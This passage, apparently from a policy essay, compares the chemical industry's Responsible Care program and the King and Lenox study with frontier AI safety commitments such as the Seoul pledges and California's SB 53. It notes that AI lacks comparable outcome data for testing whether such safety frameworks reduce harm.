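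The findings transfer best to voluntary pledges such as the Seoul commitments, which have no penalties and which companies can join partly to improve their image. They transfer less well to compliance frameworks such as those under SB 53, which sets a small penalty but lets an official investigate a breach and protects employees who report one. There are also only a few frontier developers, so each one's conduct attracts more attention than a typical chemical company's. The chemical association later began requiring members to obtain outside certification.

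King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because factories already had to report their emissions, whether or not they had joined. No comparable data exist for frontier AI. California's incident summaries will be anonymous, and each company chooses most of its own safety tests, so researchers can't yet run a similar study of whether safety frameworks reduce harm.
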